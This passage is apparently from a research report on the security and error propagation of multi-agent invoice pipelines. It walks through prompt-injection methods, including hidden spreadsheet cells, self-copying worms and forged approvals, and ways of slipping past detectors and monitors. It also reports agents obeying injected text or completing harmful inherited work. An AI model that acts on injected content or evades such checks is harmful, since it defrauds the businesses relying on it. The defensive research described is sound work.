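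Model developers seem to accept the need for this kind of testing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. OpenAI's guidance of March 2026, as Penligent summarises it, compares the most effective real attacks to social engineering (manipulating people) and recommends limiting the harm a successful attack can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Google and NVIDIA, goes further and argues that designers should treat the model itself as untrusted and enforce security in the surrounding system.

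### What current models score

OpenAI publishes separate results for direct and indirect attacks, and only the indirect results matter for the manufacturer's invoices. In both sets of results below, indirect attacks succeeded far more often. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, a model it trained through self-play, to write attacks on its other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks in August 2026. In OpenAI's indirect tests, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. In October, according to Cross, the company reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded.

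OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the larger GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 3.77%. But ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a failure rate of 8.5% for Astra on indirect attacks, compared with 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The 8.5% almost certainly comes from a harder test than the 3.77%, so a buyer who compared those two percentages would choose the weaker model.

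Anthropic's results vary just as much with the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. For coding tests, Digital Applied (2026) cites the June system card, which gives adaptive attacks a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, again with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside security company. The coding results may not carry over to invoices, because a coding agent mostly reads files in a narrow range of formats, while an invoice can have any layout.

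Anthropic also tested the newer Fable 5.2 for prompt injection, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Comparing developers, though, requires testing all the models against the same attacks, as PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* does. The company took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and planted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attackers' goals included stealing data and installing ransomware.

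| Model | Successful attacks | Margin of error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error suggest roughly 200 trials per model, so Gemini 4 Carbon's score probably represents about five successful attacks. The order near the top is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra does slightly better than Opus 5 here but worse in ctsd's figures. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is much too large to be due to chance and supports OpenAI's description of the newer model. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is not in the table.

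PromptArmor sells protection against AI risks and advertises its benchmark as having the highest attack success on leading models, so the percentages are high partly by design. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting losses. By that comparison, the manufacturer's choice of model matters a great deal, since attacks succeeded about 38 times as often against the worst model in the table as against the best.

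### A false exchange rate

A small spreadsheet experiment comes closer to the manufacturer's situation. ShiftMag's *AI agents aren’t safe from prompt injection, and spreadsheets prove it* (2026) describes an agent that had to choose the cheapest of three invented cloud hosting offers, each in its own Excel file. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5 at a low reasoning setting and had to answer in a fixed format. The writer then tried to make it choose the most expensive offer.

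In the first attempt, Claude Opus refused to write the attack until the writer explained that it was for an article. It then produced an elaborate file with an invented pricing law, hidden cells and fake system messages. Sonnet 5 ignored all of it, warned the user and chose the cheapest offer.

In the second attempt, the writer converted the expensive offer's prices into dollars at the correct rate, so that a human reader would see nothing false. A cell with white text on a white background gave the value of a dollar as €0.68 instead of €0.86, which made the offer look about 21% cheaper. Sonnet 5 used the false rate and chose the offer, and so did Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting. Opus usually added a note about the rate, while Sonnet mostly kept to the required format, which had no field for such a note.

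The writer next had a model check the files for prompt injection before the comparison. Sonnet passed all three files, while Opus detected the white text and rejected the altered one. The writer then gave the text a normal colour and put it on the third line of a cell tall enough to show only the first line or two. Opus passed that file as safe, and the comparing agent again chose the expensive offer.

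This was one writer's demonstration with made-up files, and the article doesn't give a success rate. Sonnet 5's response to the first file fits Anthropic's report that the model resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor. The false exchange rate did work, which is informative because, like a false account number on an invoice, it contained no instruction for the model to resist. Exchange rates are also normal in commercial offers.

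The remedy is similar too, because a company can take exchange rates from its own source. It can also add a warnings field to every handoff so that agents can report anything odd they notice.

### A hundred attempts

A low success rate offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who sends 100 malicious invoices has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The chance would be about 95% at the 2.87% rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Sol, and about 34% at the 0.41% rate for Fable 5 on coding tasks. To keep the risk from 100 attempts below 1%, the manufacturer would need a model that fails about once in 10,000 attempts. OpenAI reports roughly that level of resistance for direct attacks.

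Real injection attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed within 25 tries, but the success rate had reached only 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The model evidently resisted nearly every attempt in some test scenarios and failed quickly in others.

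The same thing can happen with wording. Suppose one wording in a hundred works every time and the rest never do. The average success rate is 1%, but resending a failed invoice 100 times gains the attacker nothing, while sending all 100 wordings is certain to succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. The company can reduce the attacker's chances by blocking a sender after one suspicious invoice.

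Dependence also matters across companies. Suppose 100 manufacturers use the same model and filter, and a criminal sends each of them the same invoice. If the outcomes were independent, a 1% success rate would produce about one victim on average. But similar systems tend to respond in similar ways, so it is more likely that the attack has either no victims or many on the same day.

The manufacturer can test its own chain by attacking it, but this takes many trials. If 200 independent attempts all fail, it can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1.5%. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success, and an attacker with a new method might do better.

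## How does an injected instruction pass from one agent to the next, and what stops it at the handoff?

An injected instruction spreads when an agent reads it and copies it, or a claim based on it, into a handoff that the next agent accepts as the company's own work. In the most detailed test so far, attacks carried by messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and four defences together cut that to 1.2%. But the test used older models, and some of its figures are inconsistent. Signing messages probably helps much less than it appeared to in the test, because a misled agent signs its false output like any other. There is better support for recording where each statement came from and for checking each action against rules that no message can change.

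### From the invoice to the orchestrator

Suppose the hidden passage in the €12,480 invoice gets past a filter at the manufacturer's mailbox. The extraction agent's record then contains the attacker's account number and a remark that the supplier has confirmed the change. Nothing in the record looks like an instruction, even though the hidden passage was one.

The approval agent approves the invoice and gives as its reason that the amount matches the order and the supplier has confirmed its new account. In a larger company, the orchestrator might be a language model that reads this reason, tells the payment agent to pay, and perhaps asks another agent to update the supplier record. Two agents would then have repeated the claim that the supplier confirmed the account, without saying that it came from the invoice.

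The mailbox filter examines only the email and its attachment. It never receives the record, the reason or the orchestrator's request, because the agents write those later, inside the company's systems. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the attacker needs no access to those systems, citing three earlier studies in which the compromised agent relayed the instruction through its normal way of communicating.

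Running the same filter on every message may not help against an injected instruction, because its wording changes as it passes between agents. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested an orchestrator with two agents below it, one that searched a staff database and one that sent email. The researchers planted text in a public part of the database. When an employee with access to the private part asked an ordinary question, the database agent could read the planted text, fetch everyone's social security numbers and get the orchestrator to have the email agent send them to the attacker. The access controls worked as designed, because the employee was entitled to see the data.

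With Claude Sonnet 4 in every role, none of 3,000 attempts succeeded. With GPT-4.1 mini as the two lower agents and Claude as the orchestrator, between one in 16 and one in 6 attempts succeeded, depending on the setting. The weaker model had paraphrased the instruction, so the orchestrator did not detect the attack. With Claude as the lower agents and GPT-4.1 mini as the orchestrator, at most one attempt in 84 succeeded, and in most settings none did. These are 2025 models, but the result suggests that the manufacturer should use its most resistant model for the extraction agent, which reads outside text, though it might be tempted to use a small one there to save money.

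### Borrowed authority

The attacker has no rights in the manufacturer's systems, but gets the payment agent to use its own rights for the attacker. This is the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a file of billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the records because nothing in the system checked on whose behalf it was writing.

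*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces the same problem through an invoice inbox. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise invoices, and one of the messages contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify which agent made the call, but not that a stranger's email prompted it. The paper argues that authority should shrink at every handoff, so that an agent working on a summary can't pass on permission to make payments.

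Hardy's compiler followed fixed rules, whereas a language model's decision depends on wording and on who appears to be asking. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models could be made to install malware. Fifteen did so when the instruction was hidden in a document they had retrieved, and all 18 did so when another agent made the request.

The researchers counted a model as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts worked, so that 100% isn't an attack success rate. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's commands, which makes its obedience less surprising, but a payment agent has much the same job. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports a similar relationship across 1,488 chains of interactions. Risk increased with trust between agents, although the strength of the effect varied between systems.

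The deputy can also belong to another company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes requests that exploit the receiving agent's default trust in upstream input. If the manufacturer's supplier also used agents, an attacker could trick one of them into sending the false bank details from the supplier's real system.

### Prompts that copy themselves

Early research on how injected instructions spread between agents concentrated on text that copies itself like a computer virus. In Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024), the injected text made an agent drop its task, perform one for the attacker and repeat the whole text in its output, which passed it to the next agent. The text also contained a running note where successive agents could add stolen data. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a history of such attacks, treats this demonstration and one other as the beginning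 of AI worms.

Lee and Tiwari tested chains in which one agent read a document and others planned, summarised, edited and wrote. When agents received only part of the earlier conversation, injected text rarely got past the second agent unless it told agents to copy it into their output. Text with that instruction got further, though its success rate was about 20% lower than when every agent received the full history. GPT-4o followed the injected text less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but when it did, it made fewer mistakes in carrying out the attacker's task.

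They also simulated a town in which up to 50 agents talked in random pairs. Starting from a single infected agent, the injected text reached all 50 in about 11 turns, partly because it induced the model managing the agents' memories to rate it as highly important. Without that trick, the infection died out after three turns.

A later experiment suggests that a narrow job offers some protection. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), agents with no task and no defined role were the most susceptible to self-spreading messages. A one-paragraph warning in an agent's standing instructions stopped the spread completely, and the warned agents often persuaded infected ones to drop the message. The agents in an invoice pipeline all have tasks and roles, and adding a warning is easy. However, the warning in the experiment described self-spreading ideas, so it doesn't cover a false remark about a bank account.

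Invoice fraud doesn't need self-copying text, because the manufacturer built its chain to pass account numbers and remarks, including false ones, on to the payment agent.

Lee and Tiwari proposed labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. The label alone reduced attack success by only 5%. They also tested marking the text with unusual symbols, a method Hines and colleagues had proposed for documents, but 76% of attacks still succeeded once Lee and Tiwari had adapted the attack to it. The two measures together stopped every attack, although all the attacks were handwritten and an automated search might have found one that worked.

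### Fourteen routes through six agents

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, provides the most detailed comparison of routes and defences. Their system analyses financial filings that American companies submit to the securities regulator. An orchestrator divides the work among five agents, which retrieve documents, run calculations, analyse the results, check regulatory compliance and write the output. All six have standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

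The attacker can write content that at least one agent reads, but controls none of the agents. The team prepared 50 attack texts for each of 14 routes. Two security researchers wrote the first examples, then the team used templates to produce variations and revised texts that failed in early rounds. An attack succeeded if an agent acted outside its permitted role, for example by leaking data, skipping a compliance check or corrupting what it passed on.

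| Where the attack enters | Routes and success rates | Group average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User input | Overriding the orchestrator's instructions (22%); posing as a system message (18%); redefining the task midway (16%) | 19% |
| Tool outputs | Instructions in a document (48%); in a reply from an outside service (44%); in unexpected data fields (38%); in a tool's description (42%) | 43% |
| Messages between agents | Instructions in an agent's answer (36%); flooding the receiver with text (28%); imitating a system message (34%); passing work to the wrong agent (26%) | 31% |
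| The orchestrator's coordination | Sending tasks to unsuitable agents (32%); corrupting the combined result (28%); preventing the workflow from stopping (24%) | 28% |

The manufacturer's invoice would start in the second group, as a document containing instructions, and continue in the third when the extraction agent's answer misled the approval agent. The document route had the highest success rate of all 14. Paul and Nandy also report that four of the six agents (67%) were vulnerable despite their standing instructions.

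### The four defences

The first defence attaches a cryptographic signature to every message between agents, along with a record of the agent that wrote it, the task it belongs to and the agents that contributed earlier. The receiving agent's software sets aside any message without a valid signature. An attacker would need the sender's secret key to get an inserted or altered message through this check.

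The second checks everything that enters or leaves each agent. Software compares each message with the expected format, a small classifier looks for instructions among the data, and a length limit prevents one agent from flooding another. At the manufacturer, this check would examine the extraction agent's record before the approval agent read it.

The third limits each agent to the tools its role requires. The retrieval agent can search documents but can't run code. A gateway outside the models enforces these limits, so an agent can't use other tools even if it follows an injected instruction.

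The fourth defense is to monitor the traffic between agents for anomalies. The designers map which agents should send messages to which others. A separate monitor, which can read the messages but not change them, then flags unexpected recipients, unusual volumes, odd content or steps in the wrong order.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
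| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that limiting tools eliminated every observed attempt to gain extra privileges. But the table shows that attacks through messages still succeeded 31% of the time, because an agent can do harm with the tools it is supposed to have. It can skip a check, write a false result or, if it handles payments, send money to the wrong account.

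Anomaly detection has a similar gap. It would flag the extraction agent if it suddenly contacted the payment agent directly, but not the false account number, which takes the same path as genuine ones.

The defences added only 225 milliseconds, or 4.7%, to a workflow with 15 messages. False alarms could be a bigger problem. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content, and if that rate applied independently to each of the 15 messages, nearly 30% of clean workflows would have at least one false alarm.

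### Checking the results

Some of these figures can't be right as reported. The combined rates in the bottom row average 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes in each group, but Paul and Nandy give 4.2%. The same weighting reproduces their starting figure of 31.2%, so a different method of averaging probably doesn't explain the gap. Their figure makes the defences look less effective than the weighted average does.

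The defended rates of 2.8% and 1.2% raise a more serious question because they aren't possible with the reported number of attempts. Four message routes with 50 attempts each make 200 attempts, so the group's success rate can change only in steps of half a percentage point. The researchers may have repeated the tests, but they don't mention doing so.

It's also odd that the boundary checks left attacks through messages at exactly 31%. They examine every message between agents, and their length limit is meant to prevent flooding, one of the four message routes. The same checks cut attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%. Paul and Nandy don't explain why the checks had no effect between agents.

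The starting rates depend on the models tested. The researchers ran every route on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest of the three results. The group averages may combine the worst results of different models, so a system built on any one of these models could do better than the averages. All three models date from 2024, and today's leading models resist injected instructions far more often.

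The attack texts, on the other hand, probably make the defences look more effective than they are. The team revised the texts to get past the agents' standing instructions but didn't revise them again after adding the four defences, so the attacks were tailored only to the undefended system. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attacks could succeed more often. The broad pattern is still plausible, because each defence has an obvious gap that another can cover, but the percentages are a poor guide to how much protection a company would get from installing all four.

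### A valid signature on a false message

A signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not that the message is true. When the manufacturer's extraction agent has followed the hidden passage, its software still signs the false record with the agent's key. The approval agent's software then correctly verifies the signature and passes the record on.

Paul and Nandy claim that signing stops three of the four message routes: instructions in an agent's answer, imitation of system messages, and work passed to the wrong agent. They don't claim that it stops the fourth, flooding, which succeeded 28% of the time. If flooding had kept succeeding at that rate and the other three had always failed, the average across the four would be 7%, so their explanation doesn't account for the reported 2.8%.

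Their description of the attacker further weakens the result. The attacker controls no agents and can only mislead them, so a misled agent's answer would still carry a valid signature. Signing could help against imitated system messages if agents accepted only those signed with the system's own key, and against misdirected work if the receiver checked who was allowed to assign it. If signing stopped both completely and left the other two routes unchanged, the group's success rate would fall from 31% to 16%, a reduction of about half instead of 91%.

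The reported figure would make more sense if the researchers had placed the attack texts directly in the message channel, where they would have had no valid signature. It would then measure protection against someone who has broken into the channel, which is useful but addresses a different attacker.

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in a chain of four agents, where a validator reviews each task and an executor carries it out. They replaced the validator with a program that approved everything and held the signing key. Requiring a signed approval then stopped none of the unsafe actions, because the signature showed only where the approval came from. When the executor instead looked up each action in a separate policy, no unsafe action went ahead. The policy lists which actions are allowed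 on which data, and the lookup reads no text from documents or other agents.

This comparison of signature and policy used a single run of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. The researchers derived the policy from the same labels they used to score the results. They wrote a second policy without those labels, and it also stopped every unsafe action in a related test, but it happened to agree with the labels on all 60 tasks. Stopping every unsafe action therefore shows that the executor enforced its policy, but a real company would still have to write a good one. A suitable rule for the manufacturer would be to pay only the account in the supplier record.

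Safin and colleagues also left the validator intact and planted a forged approval in a document it relied on. The validator, running on Gemma 4, approved none of the unsafe tasks, but the forgery led it to reject about half of the legitimate ones. An attacker who can't redirect the manufacturer's payments could therefore still delay them. Adding an agent that removed claims of approval before the review cut wrongful rejections from 49% to 7%. The validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped them.

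### Keeping track of who said what

Paul and Nandy's provenance record could be more useful than the signature that protects it. If the record showed that the "confirmed" account came from the invoice, the payment agent's software could reject the account no matter how many agents had approved it. This works only if the record survives every handoff, and ordinary software often discards it.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined nine open-source coding agents. When a conversation gets too long, these agents have a model summarise it and continue from the summary. Five of them first join all the messages into one plain text, with labels showing who wrote each part, and don't neutralise similar labels inside documents. An attacker can therefore put a false label in a document to make a sentence look as if the user wrote it. In 87% to 100% of the tests, the summary recorded a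 planted approval as the user's own. The other four agents store the author of each message in a separate field, which a document can't change, and the attack never worked on them. In one of the vulnerable agents, the attack succeeded almost equally often with models from three companies.

The agents then treated the false approval like a real one. In long sessions with a GPT-5.6 model, the agent carried out the attacker's command in two of five runs after a planted approval, in two of five after a genuine one, and in none without an approval. Dabirsiaghi, who works for a security company, also tested a program that compares the summary with what the user wrote. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate statements.

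These were coding agents, but an invoice pipeline can have the same flaw. In the SAP design, if the model that writes the agents' prompts combined a clerk's instructions and an invoice's remarks in one paragraph, the next agent could not reliably tell them apart. The manufacturer can avoid this by recording the source of each value in a separate field that a program fills in and no model can edit.

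### Limits on passing authority along

Role-limited tools stop the payment agent from reading email and the extraction agent from paying, but they don't control what one agent asks another to do. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) attaches a permit to each delegated task. The permit specifies who may act and for what purpose, which kinds of data, operations and destinations are allowed, and how many more times the task may be passed on. A delegating agent can narrow the permit but never widen it, and cancelling a permit also cancels every permit derived from it. A program outside the models checks each action against the permit.

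In the tests, two open models followed the injected text and proposed the actions the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 cases. The program blocked all of these actions. In longer conversations, it reduced the share of runs that leaked data from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed all their tasks.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that a program that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent a leak through a permitted destination that an outsider can observe. The manufacturer's payment agent raises a related problem. If its permit names the bank's payment interface as the destination, the program will allow a transfer to the attacker, but it will block the transfer if the permit instead lists the accounts in the supplier record.

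### Newer agents

Tests from autumn 2026 show that injected instructions still travel through current products. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) reports attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex where the injected content passed through files, memory and work delegated to other agents before the harmful action. Each case combined a task, an attacker's goal and a place to plant the text. The researchers found a successful attack for 505 of 837 cases (60%) against Claude Code and 765 of 1,016 (75%) against Codex. They had several attempts at each case, so these percentages overstate the chance that a single attempt works.

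In nearly all the successful attacks, the agent also completed the user's task. One scenario involved checking refunds against orders and payments, which is close to what the manufacturer's matching agent does. Normal steps alternate with steps that help the attacker in the same run, so a monitor can't easily tell which action to block. This is harder than spotting a message to the wrong recipient, and it probably limits what anomaly detection can achieve.

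Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, studied what happens when an agent takes over unfinished work. Across four model set-ups, agents took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks. When they inherited a record of another agent's work that was already heading towards a harmful action, they took that action in 40% to 95% of cases. This was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when someone asked for it directly.

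The researchers at Tencent generated the unsafe work artificially and tested only one handoff, so the experiment doesn't show how far such behaviour would spread. But it suggests that an agent that refuses an unsafe request when asked directly can still finish the work if another agent appears to have started it. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by giving the payment agent only the fields it needs for the transfer, and not the approval agent's reasoning or plans.

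## Where do ordinary errors begin, and do they grow or fade down the chain?

Most measured errors in document work begin when a model misreads or confuses a value, or fails to use a tool it should have used. Whether they then grow or fade depends mainly on whether a later agent can check the value against something other than the previous agent's output. In one experiment where later agents saw only their predecessor's text, most planted errors reached the final report. In experiments where later agents also had the original question, errors did less damage or tended to fade. A misread bank account number at the manufacturer would probably stay the same, because each agent would copy it exactly.

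### Misread fields

Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, tested eight models on 500 clean synthetic invoices, 350 scanned invoices from tobacco industry archives and 1,000 scanned receipts. In half the tests, the model received an image of the page, and in the other half it received formatted text that a program called Docling had produced from the page. A field counted as correct only if it matched exactly, apart from spacing and date formats.

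Some errors appear to begin before any language model sees the document. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 96.5% of fields correctly from images of the clean invoices, 92.7% from the scanned invoices and 87.5% from the receipts. When the documents were first converted to text, no model exceeded 85.5% on the clean invoices, 64.0% on the scanned invoices or 47.0% on the receipts. Every model scored about 85% on the converted clean invoices, which suggests that the parser had already lost or garbled the rest.

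Gosmar and Zenezini found the opposite. Converting pages to clean text gave their system its largest gain. A parser probably helps when it reads a page better than the model does. The smallest model Berghaus and colleagues tested fits this explanation, because on clean invoices it got only 46% of the fields right from images but 85% from converted text. The manufacturer would have to try both methods on its own invoices.

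Models did worst on the IBAN, the standard account number for euro payments, often confusing zero with the letters O or U. A model can use context to guess a smudged word, but it has almost no context for guessing a character in an account number. A simple program can catch many of these mistakes. In a German IBAN, for example, only the first two characters are letters, so an O further along must be wrong.

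Newer models probably read better than these. But the test documents were public, so the tested models may have seen some in training, which would make their scores too high.

### Missing tool calls

A model can also read an invoice correctly and then fail to act on it. In *When Agents Fail to Act*, Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026) tested three agents on 1,980 synthetic cases of reconciling invoices with a database. One agent read the document, another queried and updated the database, and the third coordinated the work and made the decision. The researchers sorted failures into 12 categories, one for each combination of three tools and four kinds of error: no valid call, wrong arguments, an error in the tool itself, and a result that caused trouble later.

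Completion rates rose sharply with model size up to 32 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 completed 13.9% of cases with 3 billion parameters, 57.3% with 7 billion, 96.6% with 14 billion and 100% with 32 billion. The 72-billion version completed slightly fewer, at 95.1%. GPT-4.1 completed every case.

In most failures, the agent never made a valid call. This was true of 65 of the 67 failures of the 14-billion version and all 97 failures of the 72-billion version. The researchers read 200 failed cases from small models and found that in about two thirds, the agent had answered in ordinary prose instead of calling the tool. In the rest, it had tried to call the tool but had made a mistake, such as using a wrong name or inventing a parameter. A prose answer may contain the right amount, so the next agent could easily assume that the database was up to date. An ordinary program can prevent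 this by checking whether the call took place.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed differently, calling a database tool with wrong arguments in 39 of its 44 failures. This would worry the manufacturer more, since a payment order with a wrong account number can still be valid.

All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and current leading models should rarely omit a simple tool call. The results matter most to companies that run small models on their own hardware to keep their documents private.

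### Four ways to arrange the agents

Kulkarni and Kulkarni compared their sequential chain with three other arrangements on 10,000 company filings, extracting 25 fields from each. In the parallel arrangement, several agents extract different groups of fields at the same time, and another agent merges the results. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor assigns the fields and sends back any with a confidence score below 0.85, at most twice. In the reflexive arrangement, a verifier checks the formats, the totals and whether the document supports each value, and the system can revise its answer up to three times.

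These results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate of the five models tested. The F1 score combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of true values that the system extracted.

| Arrangement | F1 score | Documents with at least one error | Median time | Cost per document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | 0.903 | 35.2% | 38.7 s | $0.187 |
| Parallel | 0.914 | 32.8% | 21.3 s | $0.221 |
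| Hierarchical | 0.929 | 28.2% | 46.2 s | $0.261 |
| Reflexive | 0.943 | 24.2% | 74.1 s | $0.430 |

The reflexive arrangement produced about a third fewer faulty documents than the sequential one, at 2.3 times the cost. Most of the hierarchical arrangement's advantage came from second attempts. Without them, its F1 score was 0.908, barely better than the sequential arrangement's 0.903.

Kulkarni and Kulkarni also tested a hierarchical version that reused earlier answers, sent easy fields to a cheaper model and adjusted its threshold for retries. They report that it achieved 89% of the reflexive arrangement's gain at 1.15 times the sequential cost, but their own results show about half the gain at about a fifth less than the sequential cost. Its F1 score was 0.924, compared with 0.903 for the sequential arrangement and 0.943 for the reflexive one, and it cost $0.148. By those figures, it is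 still an attractive option.

The researchers examined 500 errors, found 12 failure modes and published figures for ten. In the sequential arrangement, the most common error was failing to link values in different tables (28.4% of errors), then confusing a full year with a quarter (18.2%) and getting the unit wrong, such as thousands for millions (14.7%). Invented values made up less than 5% of errors in every arrangement. In the reflexive arrangement, 39.3% of errors involved ambiguous wording, where the system switched between interpretations and sometimes settled on the less likely one.

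These percentages can't be compared directly, because they are shares of each arrangement's errors and the arrangements made different numbers of errors. If 1 minus the F1 score roughly measures the share of wrong fields, unit mistakes fell from about 1.4% of fields in the sequential arrangement to 0.2% in the reflexive one, while mistakes over ambiguous wording rose from about 0.3% to 2.2%. Repeated revision seems to have removed errors in fields with a definite answer and added errors where the text was unclear. The estimate is rough, partly because the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of cases out of the 125 examined for each arrangement.

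The benchmark also counted any number within 2% of the true value as correct, a looser standard than paying a bill requires. An extraction agent that recorded €12,700 for the manufacturer's €12,480 invoice would have passed.

### Five stages at 98%

Suppose each of the manufacturer's five agents handles 98% of invoices correctly, their errors are independent, and no agent corrects another. Then 0.98^5, or about 90.4%, of invoices would come through without an error. Out of 10,000 invoices, about 960 would have at least one error.

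Now suppose that each agent corrects a share c of the wrong records it receives, and still spoils 2% of the correct ones. If e is the share of wrong records before a stage, the share afterwards is e(1 − c) + 0.02(1 − e). The totals after five stages change considerably:

| Assumption | Wrong invoices out of 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Independent errors, no correction | 961 |
| Each agent corrects 10% of the wrong records it receives | 787 |
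| Each agent corrects 50% of them | 375 |
| All five agents fail on the same invoices | 200 |

If each agent corrects half of the wrong records it receives, the share of wrong records levels off at about 3.8%, because each agent then corrects as many records as it makes wrong. Without correction, the share rises with every added stage.

In a real chain, the chance of correction, c, depends on the field. The three-way match can expose a misread amount but not a misread account number, so c is zero for the account number at every stage. If ordinary software copies the account number from record to record, later stages add no new errors to it, and the share of wrong account numbers stays the same as it was after extraction.

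Errors also tend to cluster in the same documents. If Kulkarni and Kulkarni's sequential system had an independent 90.3% chance of getting each of 25 fields right, only about 8% of documents would have been entirely right. The actual figure was 64.8%, so the faulty documents must have averaged about seven wrong fields each. This partly helps the manufacturer, because a bad scan that spoils several fields is easier to notice and send to a person than a single wrong digit. But it also makes a second reading less useful, because another model may misread the same page.

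### Predicting the final error with REPA

The calculation above treats a record as either right or wrong, but an agent can also soften an error, exaggerate it or turn it into a different kind of error. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how each agent responds to errors and use the results to predict the effect on the final answer. They call this method Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

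REPA runs the same task twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and keeps everything else the same. The normal run doesn't have to be correct, because REPA uses the differences between the two runs. Another language model, the observer, compares the runs at each agent's input and output. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 in four channels: factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance to the task.

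From these scores, the researchers fit two tables of weights, called maps, for each agent. The input map, A, estimates how differences in the source and in earlier agents' outputs combine in what the agent reads. The response map, M, estimates how a difference in what the agent reads changes what it writes. If f lists the incoming differences, the predicted difference in the agent's output is M × A × f. The weights in M are small for an agent that corrects errors and large for one that elaborates on them. M can also link channels, for example when a factual error in the input leads to an irrelevant answer. An agent can shrink an error in this model, but two errors can't cancel out because no weight can be negative.

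REPA predicts a new run from the planted error's score where it enters and the order in which the agents work. It goes through the agents in that order, using each one's predicted output to predict the next one's input. The result is the same as multiplying the weights along each route from the error to the final answer and adding the products. When agents send work back and forth, REPA treats every call as a separate step, so the number of routes stays finite.

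With a single channel, each map is one or two numbers. Suppose a faulty document changes what the extraction agent reads by 0.5, and the extraction, matching and approval agents have responses of 0.8, 1.1 and 0.7. The final difference is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.308. The matching agent increases the error, but the chain as a whole reduces it.

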